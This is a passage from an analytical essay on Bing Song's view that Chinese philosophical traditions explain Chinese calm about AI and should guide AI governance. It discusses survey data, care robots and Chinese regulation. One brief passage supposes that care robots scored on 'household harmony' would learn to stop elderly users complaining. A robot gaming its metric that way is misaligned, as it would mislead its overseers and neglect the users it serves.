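| South Korea | 67 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| Japan | 50 | 31 | 36 | 24 |
| United States | 38 | 64 | 25 | 24 |
| Germany | 37 | 41 | 16 | 21 |

China stands out much more for its optimism about AI than for being less nervous about it. Chinese respondents were about as nervous as Germans. The low figures for Japan and South Korea fit Song's explanation, because both countries have long Confucian and Buddhist histories. But most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent, and 58% of respondents there were nervous. The least nervous country was Israel, at 30%, where these traditions have had little influence. A Confucian or Buddhist heritage is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient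 for a country to be calm about AI. It could still make some difference, but we cannot tell how much from national averages.

Other surveys show similar enthusiasm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of data on AI, includes the 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited. It also covers a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, 88% of the Chinese respondents to that survey intentionally used AI at work and 73% were willing to trust it, compared with about half of Americans on each question. The survey was conducted online, and online surveys in emerging economies tend to reach younger, more urban and more educated people. The researchers say the differences between countries remain after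 controlling for age and education.

None of these questions was about extinction, and someone can like today's AI apps and still think that a future system might kill everyone. The closest evidence comes from the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of elite Chinese students. They ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) as the least likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

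This supports Song's observation, but only for a small and unusual group. Showing a cultural difference would also require comparing these students with similar ones in the West, who might rank the dangers in the same order. The students still took the dangers seriously. They strongly supported regulation, and in the version of the *Survey* posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, 60.7% believed that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

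### Phones, layoffs and the "last bus"

Everyday experience is a simpler explanation for the optimism. People who have watched technology improve their lives for decades expect AI to do the same. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 85% of Chinese respondents said AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, compared with 36% of Americans. Among workers, 90% in China and 49% in the United States said AI had saved them time in the past year. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* quotes a writer who says many Chinese people still see technology as a way to move up in the world.

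Ipsos also found that, in the countries most excited about AI, excitement goes with a belief that AI will improve the national economy. This pattern fits India as well as China. Trust in government might matter too, since only 31% of Americans trusted theirs to regulate AI responsibly in 2025, the lowest share of any country surveyed. But trust cannot fully explain the difference, because Singapore had the highest share, 81%, and its people are nearly as nervous about AI as Americans.

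The essay in Asterisk gives a darker explanation, that people rush to adopt AI because they fear being left behind. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost state-sector jobs as the country moved towards a market economy. Officials presented the change as inevitable, and many people concluded that their only protection was to adapt before everyone else did. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality. Official language encourages it, as when a leading state newspaper warned in 2019 that "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye". In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones.

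If this is right, some of the people who tell pollsters that AI has more benefits than drawbacks are afraid of being left behind. The Ipsos figures are consistent with that. Chinese respondents were twice as likely as Americans to expect AI to take their jobs. They were also the most likely of any nationality surveyed to say that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, at 79%. Americans were the least likely, at 49%. But India is nearly as optimistic as China and has not had the same layoffs, so layoffs cannot be the main reason for optimism everywhere.

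Song and the Asterisk essay describe much the same readiness to adapt, which Song attributes to the Book of Changes and the essay attributes to recent history. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing the industrial northeast, which the layoffs hit hardest, with the southern coast, which was booming at the time. If the layoffs shaped attitudes to AI, those attitudes should differ between the two regions, even though people in both share the same classics.

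### Chinese concern about AI risk

Many Chinese experts and officials take the dangers of AI seriously. Zeng Yi, who spoke at Song's 2018 workshop, signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November, the Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most advanced models could cause "catastrophic" harm. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that included the risk of AI escaping human control.

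In April 2026, Zeng and Xue Lan, another leading Chinese academic, joined a panel on existential risk hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Wong (2026), of the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that both countries have a strong interest in cooperating on the problem.

These ideas also reach a wider public. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) draws on 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on superintelligence. Of these, 85% were neutral. Coverage of the two most popular essays probably had more than a million readers. Writers often left out criticism of the Chinese Communist Party but kept the warnings about AI. One commenter compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car discussing dinner, unaware that the front has already gone over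 a cliff.

A million readers is not many in a country of 1.4 billion, and those who read a warning may not have believed it. But coverage has grown since 2024, and The New York Times reports that both the government and the public are becoming more cautious. The traditions have not changed in that time, so they cannot explain the change in attitudes. Some of the calm that Song noticed may have been because powerful AI still seemed far away.

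### A human-centred China

Song's explanation is hard to reconcile with her own statement that a human-centred mindset is still prevalent in "rapidly industrializing China". If so, non-anthropocentrism cannot be the main reason why most people there are calm about AI. The *Humanism, Post-humanism and Transhumanism in Transcultural Perspective* issue recounts a grim example of putting humans first during the Covid-19 epidemic. In April 2022, a health worker in Shanghai beat a pet corgi to death out of fear that it was infected. But the killing caused outrage on Chinese social media, so concern for other creatures had not disappeared.

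Gardels, who edits *Noema*, raised this problem in a note published alongside Song's essay. The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk had told him that the old Asian worldview was becoming plausible again just as it had been "lost where it originated". Gardels put the question to Yuk Hui, a philosopher who wants China to develop technology from its own view of the cosmos. Hui replied that Chinese thought could help people rethink what technology and progress are. His reply expresses a hope for the future, so it gives much more support to Song's wish to use the traditions than to her claim that they already keep people calm.

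Song's best reply is that people can abandon a doctrine but keep some of the habits that came with it. A factory manager who dumps waste into a river may still have grown up with stories about immortals and fox spirits, and so may find a non-human mind less strange. Her point about living alongside more powerful beings requires only this familiarity, not reverence for nature. Acceptance of change could also survive industrialisation, and forty years of rapid growth may even have strengthened it.

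Song could add that the traditions still have official support. Bell (2026) writes in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* that China's officially Marxist system increasingly draws on Confucianism for legitimacy. But that shows what officials find useful, which may not be what people believe. Confucianism also supports Song's argument the least of the three traditions, since its early texts rank humans highest and its modern scholars are, by her own account, the most alarmed about AI.

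The reply makes her explanation possible, but the explanation still needs evidence. A survey could ask people in China about their religious and philosophical beliefs and their fears about AI, including extinction. If practising Buddhists and Daoists were no less afraid of AI than neighbours of the same age, income and occupation, the traditions would probably explain very little.

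## What does Song want AI governance to take from these traditions?

Whether or not the three traditions explain how people in China feel about AI, Song thinks they should guide what people everywhere do about it. She argues for this in her introduction to *Intelligence and Wisdom*, which begins by criticising international organisations, governments and scientific bodies for campaigning to make their own principles global norms. Her example is the European Union, whose February 2020 white paper on AI made clear that it meant to export European values.

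In *The Morally Noble Person Is Not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) compares official documents on AI ethics and finds that every government offers its values to the whole world, though Western ones do so more assertively. China's foreign ministry addressed its 2022 position paper to all countries, but asked governments to build ethical systems "suited to their national conditions". The complaint applies less well to UNESCO. Experts from 24 countries in Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe compiled its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which warned against neglecting local knowledge.

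### Harmony, compassion and oneness

Song wants people to base the rules for new technologies on what she calls foundational values. These values should apply to all of humanity and to other beings, perhaps including conscious machines one day, so they can't be set to serve a single country's interests. They should also be open, inclusive and adaptive, because new technologies spread widely and change people's lives in ways nobody expected. And they should be grounded in the oneness of all beings.

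Song proposes harmony and compassion. Confucius said that a noble person is in harmony with others without conforming to them, while a petty person conforms without harmony. Li Chenyang describes harmony as a continuing effort to balance differences through "creative tension". Song thinks harmony would make people slower to dismiss values and practices unlike their own, and she wants the same from Brussels.

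Compassion comes from Mahayana Buddhism, the main form of Buddhism in China. Song quotes the Dalai Lama, who distinguishes it from pity because it involves a feeling of connection with others, without condescension. Since every being that feels can suffer, compassion extends beyond humans. It also protects those who have no power to press their side and might be left out of a balance of differences.

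Oneness is harder to offer to everyone because it is a claim about what the world is ultimately like. A Christian who believes that God made only humans in his image may reject it. So may the EU's expert group on AI, which wrote in 2019 that humans have a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy". If Song asks these people to accept oneness first, she does what she accuses the EU of doing.

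She can reply that harmony preserves difference, so nobody has to give up a creed to take part. But this works only if people can value harmony without believing in oneness. They probably can, since a Christian may have Christian reasons for living peacefully with neighbours unlike them. The philosopher John Rawls called agreement on the same values for different reasons an overlapping consensus. Song then has to treat oneness as one tradition's reason for the values rather than a condition for everyone.

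Harmony also has an awkward political history. Hu Jintao, then China's president, promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004, and Chinese internet users soon joked that censors had "harmonised" their deleted posts. Censorship isn't harmony under Song's definition, because enforced silence is conformity, but officials can use the word without accepting her definition.

Daoists might object to having a list of values at all. In *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, D'Ambrosio (2025) cites the *Daodejing*'s warning that once everyone knows the good as good, there is already the not-good. The *Daodejing* also treats talk of humaneness and duty as a sign that people have abandoned the dao. D'Ambrosio, an American philosopher in Shanghai, extends the criticism to self-cultivation, which Song treats as common to the three traditions. He argues that moulding people on models of virtue tries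 to make them predictable, much like AI. Song could answer that her values are adaptive, but they can guide people only if they rule something out.

### AI systems as companions

Song later turned from values to the question of what kind of thing AI is. The slides for her 2025 Tokyo lecture, *Ideas for a Changing World* (Song, 2025), begin with the common origin of everything. In the *Daodejing*, the dao gives rise to one, one to two, two to three, and three to the "myriad things". Song counts AI systems among these things, or *wu* (物), a word that covers people, other creatures, lifeless objects and artefacts. She calls AI systems "active" *wu* because they can learn, adapt, store information and make decisions.

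Song takes her ethics for dealing with wu from Zhang Zai, an eleventh-century Confucian who wrote that all people are his siblings and all things his companions. In her slides and her essay for UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* (2025), she credits Yao Zhongqiu with first applying this idea, universal camaraderie (民胞物与), to AI. The title of Yao's essay, 《人工智能，吾与也》 ("AI, my companion"), adapts Zhang's line.

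According to Big Think, Yao includes AI among the wu with which people can have friendly and mutually beneficial relationships, within the Confucian ethic of graded love. That grading puts people first when their needs conflict with a machine's. Zhang's line implies a similar ranking, since siblings are closer than companions, but Song says much less about this.

Song extends companionship even to lifeless objects, citing an old rule against wantonly wasting what heaven has made. She also thinks people can learn about themselves from things. Daoists say there is no boundary between the dao and things, so people can learn about the dao, which is beyond words, by paying attention to the things around them. So she wants people to include machines in their moral lives, mainly because machines can remind them of their duties and prompt them to reflect. Whether the machines are conscious or feel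 pain matters less to her. One of her slides puts the question "Will humans love us back?" beside hitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked across Canada with the help of strangers and was wrecked in Philadelphia in 2015.

This lets Song avoid the question of machine consciousness, which nobody can yet answer. But if a machine could suffer, its suffering would be a much better reason to treat it well than our spiritual growth, as her own value of compassion implies. Her argument also values machines mostly for what they do for humans, even though it starts by denying that humans are the centre of the world.

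A common origin is not enough to make something a companion, since landmines and the smallpox virus are also among the myriad things. Song says humans should sustain the balance of the cosmos. That duty might justify destroying both, but she does not explain how to recognise this balance.

Song's more specific idea is gongsheng, or co-becoming, which goes further than coexistence because each thing becomes what it is partly through the other. For example, people write the text that trains a chatbot, the chatbot changes how they write, and later chatbots are trained on the result. Regulators who think this way would consider how a product's users change over the years, as well as the product itself. But they couldn't use gongsheng alone to decide which changes to encourage, because a parasite and its host also shape each other.

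Song concludes that people should examine themselves first. In the UNESCO essay she describes technologies as reflections of human consciousness and intentions, and fear of AI as "a fear of fellow human beings". That is true of fear of surveillance or fraud, but less true of fear that a system will pursue a goal nobody meant to give it. Her own slides quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on this danger. Even thoughtful and decent engineers could build such a system by mistake, so they would still need to test what they build.

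### Wisdom education

For schools, Song proposes "wisdom education", a lifelong inquiry into what it means to be human and the nature of the self, mind and reality. It would have no correct answers and would not aim at personal success. She hopes it would counter the "AI-ization of humans", her term for the growing habit of measuring people against machines. She does not describe a lesson or say how a school could tell whether the teaching worked.

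Her case rests on a contrast between intelligence (智), which she associates with competence, efficiency and maximisation, and wisdom (慧), which includes understanding human limits and perhaps reaching enlightenment. She supports it with several claims about what machines cannot do, and some of these are now wrong:

- **Machines are confined to particular domains and struggle to transfer what they learn.** This was doubtful in 2025 and is now false. The same model can debug software, draft a contract and prove a theorem.
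- **Machines think in straight lines, while humans can change course.** Current models often abandon an approach that isn't working and try another. Song points out that computers represent information as binary digits, but that does not make their reasoning linear, just as the brain's electrical pulses do not make ours jerky.
- **Machines learn from data under human direction, while humans learn from experience and intention.** This still describes much of how companies train models, though models now also learn by trial and error.
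- **Machines have no emotions or inner feelings.** Nobody has a reliable test for this, so it remains open.
- **Humans can attain enlightenment.** This is a religious claim, and no improvement in machines could refute it.

The case for wisdom education does not depend on the claims that have failed, because a student whose computer can pass every exam has more reason than ever to ask what learning is for. Song might do better to drop the slide's comparison of human and machine abilities, because that comparison itself measures people against machines.

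### An illustration: a robot for an elderly father

A hypothetical case shows what Song's values might add to ordinary AI rules. Mr Lin, an 82-year-old widower, lives alone in Chengdu. His daughter, who works in Shenzhen, buys him a robot that lifts him out of bed, reminds him to take his pills and chats with him in the evenings.

A regulator would probably start with privacy, safety and transparency, which the Berggruen Institute described as widely accepted principles when it announced the Hangzhou forum. The regulator would ask who can watch the video from the robot's camera, whether Mr Lin agreed to this or only his daughter did, whether the robot could drop him, and whether he understands that he is talking to a machine. Suppose the robot satisfies the regulator on all of these points.

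Song's values apply to the household as well as the machine. To apply harmony, we would ask whether father and daughter still work out their disagreements, or whether the robot lets them avoid each other. To apply compassion, we would ask whether he is less lonely or has only stopped complaining. Gongsheng would be a reason to look at how both of them have changed after two years, and universal camaraderie a reason to repair the robot rather than scrap it. A designer who took these values seriously might have the robot offer to call the daughter before it starts a conversation of its own. The company might measure success by how often Mr Lin sees other people rather than by how long he talks to the robot.

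The values don't settle what to do if Mr Lin prefers the robot's company to his daughter's, how often she should visit, or who should pay for the robot if she can't.

These traditions leave open even what a care robot should look like. Bell suggests making care robots ugly rather than cute, so that people are less likely to form an illusory attachment to them. Jennifer Bourne, a colleague of Song's, argues by contrast that people can come to see a robot as a genuine companion if designers adapt its voice, appearance and manner to the local culture. Her chapter appears in the Berggruen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Relations*, which also contains Song's chapter "Universal Camaraderie".

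Bella Pei Wang (2026), in *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship*, objects to constant companionship. Two Confucian classics, the *Great Learning* and the *Doctrine of the Mean*, teach people to watch over themselves when alone, because only then can they find out whether their goodness is sincere. In her account, real friendship is between people who have already begun this work. She therefore considers a chatbot that promises its users they will never be alone "morally corrosive".

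Wang and Song both judge a companion by what it does for a person's character, and Song also complains that today's digital companions do not prompt self-reflection. But Wang thinks self-examination requires time without company, while Song thinks the right companion can encourage it. Wang's point would justify giving Mr Lin's robot quiet hours but not taking it away, because she distinguishes solitude that people use for reflection from a lack of human contact, and an old man living alone may have too little contact already.

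### From values to rules

China has an official principle that resembles Song's. In 2019 a government committee put "harmony and friendship" first in a list of eight principles for AI, and in 2021 it called for "human–computer harmony and friendliness", along with self-reflection and self-discipline at every stage of an AI system's life. Song's book came out in 2020, so it cannot have inspired the 2019 principle. The 2021 document is more human-centred than Song's position, since it calls for "people-centered" AI and makes humans ultimately responsible.

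Fung and Etienne (2021) compare the 2019 list with the EU's in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* and conclude that the Chinese principles "are not paths to regulation" but are meant to guide developers towards the common good. Under the EU's principles, for example, AI must be fair, while under the Chinese principles developers should eliminate prejudice as far as possible.

Fung and Etienne also warn that the same word can stand for different commitments. Both lists include privacy, but the European version protects people from companies and the state, while the Chinese version leaves the state full access to personal data. Governments could likewise agree on harmony and mean different things by it.

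China has since made binding rules that would probably cover Mr Lin's evening chats. They took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they require safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users. The draft also banned simulating an elderly user's relatives, according to Mayer Brown (2026), which would prevent the robot from talking to Mr Lin as if it were his late wife.

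A Confucian might well approve of that ban, but it need not come from Confucianism. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes the draft's purpose as preventing addiction and other psychological harm, which people of any philosophy can want. The draft did invoke tradition elsewhere, requiring training data to fit "socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. Such a rule gives tradition legal force but lets officials decide what the tradition is, which is hard to reconcile with Song's wish for open and inclusive values.

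Engineers would face a similar problem if they tried to program harmony into a machine. D'Ambrosio argues that "AI itself is an ethic", because it treats the world as a mathematical problem whatever values people give it. For example, computer scientists define one kind of privacy precisely, as a limit on how much including one person's data can change what anyone learns from a dataset. A robot could meet that standard and still leave Mr Lin feeling watched in his bathroom.

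D'Ambrosio also tells the story of the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter a sweet each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, so she made her brother drink more water. A company that scored its robots on household harmony might likewise end up with robots that are good at stopping old people from complaining. In his earlier article in *Humanism, Post-humanism and Transhumanism in Transcultural Perspective*, D'Ambrosio recommends Chinese philosophy to AI researchers as a helpful partner but denies that it is a "silver bullet". That role is more modest and easier to defend than supplying the foundations.

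A vague value can still be useful in law. Human dignity is no more precise than harmony, yet German judges have used it to decide cases for decades. They can do so because the constitution makes dignity binding and a court has the power to interpret it. Song proposes no comparable institution for harmony, and she may have a Confucian reason not to want one, since Confucius distrusted government by punishment.

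### What Song has proposed in practice

Song's articles on data and social credit propose more specific policies. In *Big data as the next public good*, she argues that clicking "agree" gives people no real choice, so the personal data they share on a platform should become a public good, with companies as its custodians. She suggests that companies either pay a share of their annual income into public funds or have exclusive use of the data for three to five years and then release it, much as drug patents expire. She would rather regulate how companies collect and use data than give individuals more rights to refuse or withdraw consent.

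The second option looks alarming for Mr Lin, whose robot records him at home. Song asks companies to handle data securely, but she does not say how they could publish such records without exposing the people in them. She accepts that her plan might leave individuals at the mercy of the state. She replies that profit-seeking companies are no safer and that governments at least "pledge loyalty to public interest". But that pledge gives individuals little protection without courts or elections to enforce it.

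EUISS's *Creating a state-led market* recounts how China has since given individuals more protection against companies, through a series of rules that led to the Personal Information Protection Law in 2021. Song wrote her article soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 and based her argument on competition, innovation and inequality. She does not mention harmony, compassion or any of the three traditions there, so her most detailed policy shows little of what the traditions would add to AI governance.

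Song appeals to tradition in *The West May Be Wrong About China's Social Credit System*, written before 2020, which discusses the government's plan to reward trustworthy behaviour and punish the untrustworthy. She argues that China's rulers have promoted good conduct for thousands of years and that many citizens want help against widespread fraud. But she criticises the local trials. Some schools and universities had turned students away because of their parents' low scores, and Suining County had deducted points from residents who petitioned the authorities without permission.

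Song asks the central government to consult scholars and policy advisers, keep reviewing the trials, and make rules to restrain overzealous local officials. These are sensible checks that China needs. A commentary published by the European University Institute agrees with her that outsiders misunderstand social credit, but warns that the Chinese state faces fewer constraints when it experiments with new technologies. Song does not include residents among the people to consult, although public and media anger made Suining's leader apologise and revise the scheme.
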